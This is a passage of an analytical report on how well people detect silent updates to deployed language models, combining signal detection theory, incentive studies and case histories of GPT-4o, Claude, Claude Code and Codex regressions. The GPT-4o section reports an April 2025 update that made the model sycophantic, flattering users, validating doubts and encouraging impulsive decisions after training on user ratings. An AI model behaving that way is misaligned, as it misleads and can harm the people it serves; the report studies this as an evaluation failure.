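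Feedback is even scarcer, because users seldom find out whether a silent update they suspected was real, and they usually never hear about the ones they missed. Announcements confirm that something changed, but often before users have had a chance to notice it unprompted. False alarms are especially hard to unlearn, because providers rarely announce that nothing has changed. Other users' complaints help little, since those users have no better way of knowing whether the model changed.

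Some developers can call dated versions of a model, so they can run the same prompts through the old and new versions, guess which is which, and then check. After enough rounds, they would have had much the same training as Milička's feedback group, but on the differences that matter for spotting an update. No study described here has tried this with people, and Evaluator 3's experience suggests that developers would have to keep checking with each new version.

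## Do payment and personal stakes improve detection?

An evaluator may earn a bonus for correct answers, depend on a model for a living, feel attached to it, or have a public reputation for spotting changes. Any of these stakes might help them detect smaller changes, or might only make them quicker to complain.

Nobody seems to have varied what evaluators stood to gain or lose while they compared two versions of a language model. The experiments below come from other tasks, such as spotting faked videos and checking facts in AI answers. The research on attached users concerns real model changes, but it mostly analyses what people wrote once they knew about the changes.

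### How payoffs move the criterion

Signal detection theory gives the best criterion for any set of payoffs. After each session with a model, an evaluator either reports a change or stays silent. Reporting is the better bet if the evaluator's impression of difference is at least β* times as likely to arise in a changed session as in an unchanged one:

β* = [P(no change) ÷ P(change)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

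A correct rejection is a session in which the model's behaviour hasn't changed and the evaluator reports no change. The first part of the formula depends on how rare changes are, and the second on how much each outcome matters.

If the model has changed in one session out of ten and the payoffs are equal, β* is (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (2 ÷ 2) = 9. Now suppose the evaluator's job depends on catching changes, so that hits and misses count nine times as much. The second part becomes 2 ÷ 18, and β* falls to 1. The corresponding value of c is the natural logarithm of β* divided by d′. For an evaluator with a d′ of 2, who judges 200 sessions of which 20 are changed, the results are:

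| | Equal payoffs | Hits and misses count nine times as much |
|---|---|---|
| β* | 9 | 1 |
| Criterion, c | 1.10 | 0 |
| Hit rate | 46% | 84% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 16% |
| Real changes reported | 9 | 17 |
| False alarms | 3 | 29 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2 | 2 |

With the higher stakes, this evaluator catches nearly twice as many real changes, but most of the reports are now wrong. An employer who minds missed changes far more than false alarms may still prefer this, though each report deserves less trust.

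The effect is more extreme for a less sensitive evaluator. Ruth's d′ was 0.51, so her best c under equal payoffs would be about 4.3, which means never reporting a change. With the higher stakes, she should report a change in 42% of sessions, even though she would be no better at detecting one.

Real updates may be much rarer than one session in ten. The model "deepseek-chat" had ten releases in nineteen months, or about one every 58 days. For someone who asks each morning whether the model has changed since yesterday, equal payoffs would give a β* of about 57. A rumour that the provider has been altering its models would raise that person's estimate of P(change) and so lower β*, even if the rumour were false.

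### A bonus for correct answers

*Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021) tested whether money helps people recognise deepfakes, which are software-manipulated videos. In the study, 210 people each watched 16 ten-second clips and judged whether each clip was authentic or fake. The researchers randomly assigned 72 of them to receive an extra £3 if their answer to one randomly chosen clip was correct. Another 74 had no bonus, and the other 64 read a warning about the dangers of deepfakes.

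The bonus group averaged 9.24 correct answers out of 16, and the group without a bonus averaged 9.11. Sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups either. It averaged 0.48 overall, close to Ruth's.

The bonus didn't move the criterion, although the payoff rule suggests that it should have. Participants knew that half the clips were fake, and both kinds of mistake cost the same, so β* was 1 and the best c was 0. But they answered "authentic" 67% of the time (an average c of 0.52), and those with the bonus did so almost as often as those without it. Adjusting would have gained them only about six pence, because Köbis and colleagues' figures imply that an unbiased person with average sensitivity would have been right 59.6% of the time, compared with the actual 57.6%.

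Köbis and colleagues conclude that people failed because they lacked ability, not motivation. This is plausible, but the experiment was a weak test of whether stakes improve detection. More than three-quarters of the participants rated their motivation at 6 or 7 out of 7, with no significant difference between groups. Each additional correct answer added only about 19 pence to the expected bonus. With groups of this size, the bonus could also have raised accuracy by four or five percentage points without a clear effect in the results.

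Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) offered more money for a task closer to judging a language model. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked online workers to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Some workers could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they got at least 80% right. The comparison covers 280 sentences for which an AI fact-checker's confidence was low. Among workers without AI help, those offered the bonus were right 68.9% of the time and those not offered it 67.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

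The bonus may have helped with harder sentences. On sentences the AI fact-checker had got wrong, workers' accuracy was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it (p = 0.049). Judging from the overall figures, their accuracy on the other sentences was slightly lower with the bonus, at about 70% compared with 71.3%. The gain could come from closer reading. It could also come from a shift in criterion, if the bonus made workers readier to call any sentence false and most of the fact-checker's mistakes were false sentences it had accepted.

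The 80% target may also have been too high to motivate many people. Someone who is right 70% of the time and judges 36 sentences, about the average in these experiments, would reach it about one time in nine.

Practice seems to have helped these workers more than money did. Jain and colleagues later drew on the same pool of workers, who by then had more fact-checking experience. The workers' unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round. Some of that rise could have come from weaker workers dropping out.

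Two other recent experiments suggest that pay can affect effort when people work with AI. *ChatBench* (2025) describes two pilot studies in which people answered test questions alone or with a chatbot. The second pilot paid a small bonus for each correct answer. Its average accuracy on maths questions was higher than the first pilot's in 19 of 27 comparisons, and conversations were slightly longer. But the pilots were separate, and the researchers worried that the bonus would tempt people to look up the answers. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a bonus spread evenly over all the cases tended to misdirect people's effort, while one concentrated on the cases where human input was most useful raised accuracy. But someone watching for a silent update doesn't know in advance which answers deserve extra effort.

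Differences in pay can also distort comparisons between studies. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 88 papers on human–AI decisions, of which 47 mentioned a bonus on top of base pay and 41 mentioned only base pay. If evaluators in one paper do better than those in another, their payment terms may be part of the reason.

### When trying harder helps

The weak effect of these bonuses is fairly typical. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for good performance. The most common result was no effect on average performance, though higher pay often made results less variable, probably because fewer people answered carelessly. The review did not pool the data, so it could have missed a modest effect that the individual experiments were too small to detect.

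Camerer and Hogarth explain the mixed results by distinguishing effort from "cognitive capital", the skills and methods a person brings to a task. Payment increases effort immediately, but it can't replace years of training in an hour-long experiment. It helps most when people can do the task but would otherwise get bored. Camerer and Hogarth cite another review, by Bonner, Young and Hastie, which found that incentives often improved performance on tasks such as spotting typing errors. Checking a hundred model answers for missing citations is a similar task, so a bonus might well help.

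In one experiment in the review, Libby and Lipe asked people to study 28 accounting controls and then either recall them or pick them out from a longer list. People who could earn money for correct answers worked about three minutes longer than those on a flat fee. They recalled 12.0 items, compared with 9.8 for the flat-fee group, but the difference in recognition was smaller, at 16.3 compared with 15.8. Trying harder might therefore help more when users have to remember how an older version of a model behaved than when they can compare both versions' answers side by side.

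Trying harder can also make people less accurate. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict which students had won honours, and gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. People without a bonus mostly followed the formula and got 66% right, while those with a bonus tended to abandon it for their own judgement and got 63% right. An anxious evaluator might make the same mistake by dropping a dull but reliable method, such as counting refusals, in favour of an overall impression.

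By these accounts, a bonus is most likely to reduce lapses of attention, which need not lower the evaluator's detection threshold.

### Can effort replace knowledge?

The GPQA question set (Rein et al., 2023) gives some idea of how far effort can make up for missing knowledge. Specialists wrote its 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, spending over half an hour per question on average with unrestricted web access.

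Random guessing would get 25% of the answers right. If people guess at random whenever they don't know an answer, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%. The outsiders clearly made an effort but still did far worse than the specialists.

The gap is larger than it would be for ordinary questions because the writers were trying to produce questions that non-experts couldn't answer. The figures also don't compare people who had more to gain with people who had less, so they show the limits of effort rather than the effect of a particular payment. They still suggest that if an update made a model worse at advanced chemistry, a worried non-chemist could spend half an hour checking each answer and miss most of the new errors.

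GPT-4 scored 39% on the hardest 198 questions when the set came out, and later models have done much better. So a non-expert who asks a strong second model to check the first may now detect errors that half an hour of searching would have missed, though the knowledge would come from the second model.

### Rewards and rare targets

Model updates are rare relative to daily use, and people tend to miss rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it worries radiologists and airport security managers.

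The payoff rule predicts something like this even if people's eyesight and attention stay the same. At a prevalence of 1%, equal payoffs give a β* of 99, so an observer who wants to make few mistakes should say "nothing there" unless the evidence is very strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect as a shift in criterion.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward reduces the low-prevalence effect, and the work on motivation and false feedback reports that both do the same. But paying people more for hits lowers the optimal criterion, β*, so it should reduce misses even if people get no better at telling targets from non-targets.

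Earlier attempts to help people find rare targets show why false alarms matter. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people search more slowly and having them work in pairs. Only one method increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. It interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right.

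Observers in these experiments know what the target looks like, but someone waiting for an unannounced update usually doesn't. A reward for finding the update might therefore have less effect on where they look and more on how readily they report something.

### Livelihoods

Greater exposure is one clear advantage for people whose work depends on a model. A copywriter who runs similar briefs through a model every day reads hundreds of comparable answers, which is closer to testing with a fixed set of prompts than ordinary chat is. Like the legal translator in the earlier example, the copywriter may detect a smaller change simply because they have more relevant evidence.

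The same dependence makes a missed change more harmful, which lowers the best criterion for reporting a change. It also gives people reasons to complain that have little to do with detection. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied posts on X after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most users, then restored it as an option within days. Of 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from a nine-day period, about 13% described practical dependence on GPT-4o, often for work.

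Some of these users had learned the model's quirks and built their working methods around its outputs. One called it a partner in their creative business. Such users would have to spend days rewriting prompts even if a new model were just as good but different. How strongly they complained may therefore reflect the effort of adapting more than how much quality changed. Paying developers who reported a decline in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a similar stake in how their tool behaved.

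OpenAI had announced the switch, so the #keep4o users did not have to detect it. Lai's sample also came from only 381 accounts, which averaged nearly four posts each. People who noticed no difference had little reason to use the hashtag.

### Attachment to GPT-4o and companion apps

Emotional attachment appeared in about 27% of the posts, more often than work did. One user told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected Japanese and English comments on the same switch. Those users also described the old model as warmer and its removal as the loss of a companion.

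Attachment could make someone better at noticing a change in tone. People who talk to a model for hours every day see a lot of its usual manner, and they care about small differences in warmth that a programmer might ignore. But they also have reason to report a change on weaker evidence. If they miss a replacement, they could end up confiding in what feels like a stranger, while a false alarm does them little harm. After the model had disappeared once, they also had reason to think another change was likely.

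Research on companion apps has the same difficulty. Lai summarises studies of Replika, whose provider removed erotic role-play in 2023, and of Soulmate, which shut down. Users described the events as something like a death, and many Replika users felt betrayed. These reactions show how much the changes mattered to users, but they aren't evidence of unusual sensitivity, since anyone would notice that an app now refused a familiar request or no longer existed.

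In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested whether newer OpenAI models had really become colder. They sent the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios, such as grief and panic attacks, and repeated each scenario five times. An automated system scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
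|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The empathy scores did not differ significantly. The newer models were better at recognising when someone was in danger, but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users noticed this shift and mistook it for a loss of empathy.

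That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because no users rated the replies. A language model scored them using the researchers' own rubric, and most empathy scores were near the top of the scale, where differences are hard to see. The experiment also tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5 that many of the protesters had complained about, and used short scripts, without the months of shared history that some people had with GPT-4o. The users could have been right that the tone had changed, and even about its warmth, even if the scores didn't show it.

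None of these studies tested whether attached users could tell unlabelled replies from the old and new models apart. Their evidence is about preference and grief, so it does not establish whether attachment makes anyone more sensitive to a change they have not been told about.

### Reputation

Some people publicly track whether models have got worse, and being right matters to their reputation. How this affects them should depend on whether anyone can check their claims. Suppose one session in ten is changed, being first to report a real change earns 10 points, and a false alarm loses 1. If misses and correct rejections score nothing, β* is 9 × (1 ÷ 10), or 0.9, and the person should report changes freely. If a false alarm loses 10 points instead, β* is 9.

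The first case is probably more common on social media, where people may never face consequences for a mistaken claim. A professional tester whose client can rerun the tests is closer to the second case, and has good reason to collect more answers before reporting a change. The extra answers would improve detection, but caution alone would only reduce the number of reports.

Stakes sometimes make people more realistic about their own ability. Köbis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Köbis and Mossink in which people overrated their ability to tell AI text from human text, but not when they could earn money by estimating it accurately. The deepfake experiment also paid people 50 pence if their estimate came within one of their true score, but they still overestimated how well they had done.

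## How well did testers and users catch real changes in deployed models?

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published two investigations into apparent declines in their services. The investigations give dates, and sometimes sizes, for real changes that people encountered in ordinary use, so they bear directly on whether people detect such changes. But nobody controlled what the evaluators already knew or counted the people who noticed nothing.

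### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24–25 April 2025 that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful on their own, including one that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward in training. Together, the changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

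OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not actively announce it, so most users had no particular reason to look for it. After two days of watching usage and feedback, the company could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI has experienced model designers talk to each new version and judge how it behaves. Before the launch, some of them said that this one felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly named sycophancy. Like the observers in Howe and Webb's portrait experiment, they may have detected more than they could describe. But they knew they were testing a new version, so they had to detect only that something was wrong with it, not that it had changed.

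OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. This was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings used in training. Users who enjoyed the flattery would have rated the new version highly whether or not they noticed a change.

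OpenAI launched the update because of those users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It then changed its launch rules so that problems with personality, reliability or deception can block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the metrics look good. It also promised a test for sycophancy and, for some updates, an opt-in trial phase for users.

In signal detection terms, OpenAI lowered its criterion for blocking a launch. That should block more bad updates but also more harmless ones, and the balance depends on how well testers can tell the two apart. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If some testers had called every one of them slightly off, their warning in April was uninformative. OpenAI has not published how often testers described updates that way.

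### Claude, August and September 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o reached every ChatGPT user who chatted with that model. The faults in Anthropic's Claude a few months later reached only some requests, which made them much harder to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change to load balancing on 29 August, the share grew, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
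- From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, or code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- Also in late August, new code exposed an old compiler bug that could remove the most likely token from consideration. Anthropic confirmed this for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for two other models. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

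Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August because the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, though staff did not immediately connect the two. In its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped to isolate the faults.

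Anthropic's engineers ran benchmarks, made spot checks and tried changes on a small group first, but the evaluations missed the problem users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

The users' reports were better evidence that something was wrong than of what was wrong, because three faults with different symptoms looked like one vague decline. Anthropic also felt it had to deny that it ever lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

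### How many users could have noticed?

People who never received a faulty answer had nothing to detect. If a share p of requests goes wrong, a user who makes n independent requests meets the fault at least once with probability:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the initial rate of 0.8%, a user who made 50 requests had a 33% chance of encountering the routing fault. The table also uses the peak rate on Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, and the rate in the worst hour on Anthropic's own service.

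| Share of requests affected | 10 requests | 50 requests | 500 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (Bedrock, peak) | 2% | 9% | 59% |
| 0.8% (from 5 August) | 8% | 33% | 98% |
| 16% (worst hour) | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |

This limits the hit rate of even a perfect evaluator. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the real hit rate among people who sent 50 requests could not exceed 33%, or 18% if only half the misrouted answers were recognisably worse. Someone who sent 500 requests was about 13 times as likely to encounter the fault as someone who sent ten.

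Getting a bad answer isn't enough to detect a fault either. Suppose 5% of Claude's answers are poor even when everything works. Fifty requests would then produce an average of 2.5 poor answers from ordinary causes and at most 0.4 from the routing error. By the formula used earlier for refusal rates, detecting a rise from 5% to 5.8% would require checking about 12,500 answers from before the fault and 12,500 from after it began. Many of the complaints in early August may therefore have been prompted by ordinary poor answers rather than by the fault.

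The requests were not really independent, because once a conversation reached the wrong server, later messages in it tended to go there too. Suppose a user's 50 requests form five conversations of ten, and each conversation stays on one kind of server. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, only 4% of such users would encounter the fault, and the rest could truthfully report no problem. Those affected would get ten misrouted answers in a row, which are far easier to notice than isolated ones.

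Anthropic received contradictory reports and found them confusing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the incident had at least one misrouted message, so the other 70% had none to notice, however observant they were.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made in spring 2026 to the software around its models, all of which affected Claude Code.

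The first change was deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

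Those complaints are weak evidence of detection, because Anthropic had explained the new setting in a message inside the program and listed it in the public changelog, although Fortune (2026) described the change as quiet. Some users missed both. When Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, discussed the complaints on Hacker News (as bcherny), one user replied that they had learned of the new default only after the quality "nosedived", and that they had lost about a day's work as a result. This is close to an unprompted detection, but the user gave this account afterwards, and anyone who had missed both the message and the decline would have had no reason to post.

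Anthropic did not announce the second fault because it did not know about it. On 26 March, engineers changed Claude Code to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it discard reasoning at every later turn as well, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, and some reached their usage limits sooner than expected, all of which Anthropic attributes to the bug.

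These are probably the most convincing hits in the four incidents, because the symptoms fit a cause that users could not have read about. However, Anthropic compiled the list of symptoms when it already knew the cause, and complaints about Claude Code had been common for weeks before the bug existed.

The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and daily use by staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside Anthropic. The company took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

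The third change came on 16 April, together with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the line on 20 April. If that was a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, a tester would need about 3,750 tasks on each version to detect it, and hardly any user completes that many in four days. Users could easily have noticed the shorter messages, but those who had just switched to Opus 4.7 could not tell whether the new model or the new instruction was responsible.

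### Where the Claude Code complaints went wrong

Users did worse at explaining the decline than at noticing it. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes a popular theory that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model to cut costs or free computing power for Mythos, a stronger model then in testing. Anthropic denied this. The theory had some basis, because lower effort uses less computation, and the company admitted to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, that demand had stretched its infrastructure. But the theory doesn't fit the second fault, which was accidental and used up people's allowances faster. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, concluded that the complaints reflected real problems, though not in the models themselves.

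Estimates of the size of the decline were also unreliable. Nolan reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec claimed a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks. That single figure doesn't show which of these got worse. Nolan also cites tests by another security firm, Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 39,000 tasks per model. Comparing two models also can't show whether Claude Code got worse in March.

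Some people complained about Claude in other companies' products. In *Is Opus 4.6 broken?*, Peter_Jaeger wrote on the forum of Cursor, another programming tool, that around the middle of the previous week the model had begun to write buggy code and leave plans unfinished. The reply was that nothing was broken. In the Hacker News discussion with bcherny, a user of the tool pi.dev argued that Claude's models had become unusable over the past month even though the tool had barely changed.

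Anthropic's three changes did not affect its API, which other companies' software uses to connect directly to Claude. If these people's tools used the API, the confirmed faults don't explain their complaints. Some of the complaints may have been false alarms, perhaps encouraged by news of the other complaints. But Cursor and pi.dev have their own settings and prompts, and changes to these could have made the answers worse.

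### The analysis of 6,852 sessions

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed the most detailed complaint about Claude Code in April 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* connected the GitHub account to her. The complaint's logs seem to have come from another programmer, benvanik (2026), who published the analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The analysis covers 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file) between 30 January and 1 April.

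| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Self-corrections ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These measures strengthen the complaint because a model that edits files without reading them is likely to break things, and anyone with old logs can count how often it happens. The differences are also much too large to be chance variation between otherwise similar sessions.

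However, the sessions in the two periods differed. In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March, he ran between five and more than ten at a time, across ten projects. Different work can need a different amount of reading, so the logs are not a comparison of answers to the same inputs. The good period also contains far fewer edits, about 1,160 compared with about 14,900 in the bad one, based on the percentages given.

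Some of the other figures are much weaker evidence. One comes from a script that stopped the model from giving up early when it used phrases such as "good stopping point". The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But benvanik wrote it in response to those failures, so the lack of earlier triggers is no evidence that the model had behaved better. The analysis also counts 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March. Since benvanik typed 5,608 prompts in February, and each needs at least one request, the February count must be far too low.

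Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis and ended it with a plea to "give me back my ability to think". The model therefore helped choose and interpret the evidence against its own service, and it did not always interpret it well. In one section, it argues that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to server load, because the typical amount of reasoning varied 8.8-fold between hours of the day after 8 March, compared with 2.6-fold before. The larger figure depends on one hour with 13 observations. Without that hour and another with 50, the variation after 8 March is also about 2.6-fold.

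The analysis's main claim was that quality fell when Claude Code began to hide the model's reasoning in early March. Cherny, replying for Anthropic, said that this changed only what users saw. The saved logs no longer contained the reasoning, and he suggested that Claude had wrongly concluded from this that the model wasn't reasoning.

This objection is reasonable, but it applies to only part of the evidence. Counts of reads, edits and interruptions don't depend on whether the reasoning is visible. The analysis also estimated the length of hidden reasoning from an encoded signature attached to each block. Where both were available, the signature and the length of the reasoning correlated very closely (r = 0.971). On that estimate, reasoning was already two-thirds shorter by late February, when all of it was still visible. Cherny pointed to two other causes. A change on 9 February that let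 the model decide how long to reason came early enough to explain this drop, but the lower default effort came only in March.

This complaint is hard to count as a hit, mainly because of its timing. Files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the first week of February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic confirmed. The logs end on 1 April, so they cover a week of the second fault and none of the third. The analysis's author also said on Hacker News that the decline had continued for a month with effort set to maximum. If so, the lower default could not have caused it. Something about the sessions changed, but the cause could have been the new model that arrived in February, the larger workload or a fault that Anthropic never found.

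Another user, Christie (2026), analysed such logs more carefully in *Opus 4.5 → 4.6*, a study of a known model change. He compared 2,837 of his own Claude Code tasks across the two models and calculated the statistics with fixed scripts. The newer model used about 44% more tool calls per task and wrote about 2.5 times as much. Of 529 overall comparisons, only 21 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Without correction, about 26 would have been significant at the 5% level even if nothing had changed. Laurenzo and benvanik's analysis reports dozens of differences with no such correction.

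### Codex, autumn 2025

OpenAI also investigated complaints about its programming tool, Codex, but found no single large fault. The complaints had grown around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. OpenAI had seen nothing wrong in its own use of the tool or in its main product statistics. In late October, the company assigned a team of engineers to the problem full time for a week, moved all its staff to the same setup as customers and began sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

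*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) lists the smaller problems the team found. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. A bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When a conversation outgrows the model's capacity, Codex replaces it with a summary. Each replacement made answers worse, and a growing share of sessions included one.

Some of the decline may therefore have come from the way people used Codex. Long conversations contained more summaries, and users were connecting more outside tools. Users could have been right that their answers had got worse but wrong that the model had changed. Some also complained that tasks took longer, although response times had improved overall. In a few of these reports, the model kept retrying tasks with longer time limits, which may explain the delays.

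The investigation missed at least one serious fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, a Codex user, describes how a release on 1 October began removing certain settings when Codex ran other programs. Programs that relied on particular graphics or mathematical libraries then switched to much slower methods without an error message. Fitch found the cause by comparing the same commands inside and outside Codex. One test took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it.

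Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI fixed it the next day, 100 days after the faulty release. Most of this account comes from Fitch, but OpenAI confirmed slowdowns of more than tenfold in its release notes and thanked Fitch for the investigation. The fault affected the programs around the model, not the model's answers, so users who blamed the model would have been wrong. It also affected only people with particular setups, and they could notice it only if they did certain kinds of work.

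Complaints about Codex continued after OpenAI published its findings. In *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading*, a thread on the company's forum, one user wrote that the tool had become progressively worse, but conceded that "maybe it's me". The user got better answers to the same questions from rival tools, which suggests those tools were better but doesn't show that Codex had changed. Without a confirmed cause, nobody can count the complaint as a hit or a false alarm. The fault in Fitch's case went unexplained for over three months, so a company's failure to find a cause is weak evidence that there isn't one.

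### Why confirmed faults make complaints look reliable

Users deserve some credit in these incidents, since their complaints led companies to real faults that internal tests had missed. But the public record leaves out faults that nobody noticed, and it usually leaves out false alarms, because a company has nothing to publish when users complain about an unchanged service.

Suppose a service has a fault in 10 weeks out of 100, and complaints surge in 8 of those 10. How much a surge means depends on what happens in the other 90 weeks:

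| Unchanged weeks with a surge | False alarms | Share of surges with a real fault | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 64% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 18 | 31% | 1.7 |
| 60% | 54 | 13% | 0.6 |

In all three cases, a list of confirmed incidents would contain the same eight faults, each with a surge of complaints. Readers of that list would think users were equally good at detecting faults in each case, even though nearly nine in ten surges in the last case were false alarms.

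The real false alarm rate is unlikely to be close to zero. In both Claude incidents, Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, which means there are always some complaints. Anthropic and OpenAI have dated records of feedback and deployments, so they could estimate how often complaints rise when nothing has changed. Neither seems to have published such an estimate.

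The incidents are also poor comparisons between kinds of evaluator. OpenAI's designers had doubts about GPT-4o when its trial users did not, but the designers were looking for faults, while the users were using ChatGPT and rating some of its answers. Many of the loudest complaints about Claude Code came from professional programmers who relied on it all day. They had expertise, practice and a stake in the result, but they also sent far more requests than casual users, which gave them more chances to encounter a fault.

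## How often do people report changes that did not happen?

Researchers can measure users' false alarm rate in an experiment, where they know what changed, but not from the public record of confirmed incidents. Two experiments come close to measuring it for AI systems, one with texts by a language model and the other with face-recognition software.

### One planted difference

Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and analysed the answers of 47. Each person compared two groups of ten texts by GPT-4o-mini and described any general differences between them. The texts were about 30 words long, because people in a pilot study had felt overwhelmed by longer ones. The researchers told participants that there might be no difference, one or several.

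In one task, the texts described a doctor, and the planted difference was the doctor's gender. In the other, the texts described a harvest. The researchers generated all the harvest texts from the same prompt, then replaced the crops in one group with maize and beans, so the crops were the only systematic difference between the two groups.

Without help, fewer than 60% of participants found the gender difference and only 25% found the crop difference. In the harvest task, 54% reported other differences, such as hard work, machinery or farm size.

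Each participant did one of the two tasks with a hint, which listed words that software had found to be more common in one group ("her", or "maize, beans") and named that group. Significantly more people found the planted difference with the hint, especially the crops, and the average time spent on the harvest task fell from 301 seconds to 207.

The hint did much less to prevent false reports, which fell from 54% to 43%. If the 47 people were split as evenly as possible, those figures correspond to 13 of 24 people and 10 of 23, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Hedderich and colleagues suggest that people kept looking because nobody had told them the hint covered every systematic difference.

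Some of these false reports may have been accurate descriptions of the texts on the screen. Suppose 40% of harvest descriptions mention hard work, whichever group they are in. Two groups of ten will differ by three or more mentions about a quarter of the time. With five independent themes like this, at least one will differ by that much 77% of the time. A participant could count the mentions correctly, and their only mistake would be treating the gap as a general difference. Users can make the same mistake when they compare last week's answers with this week's.

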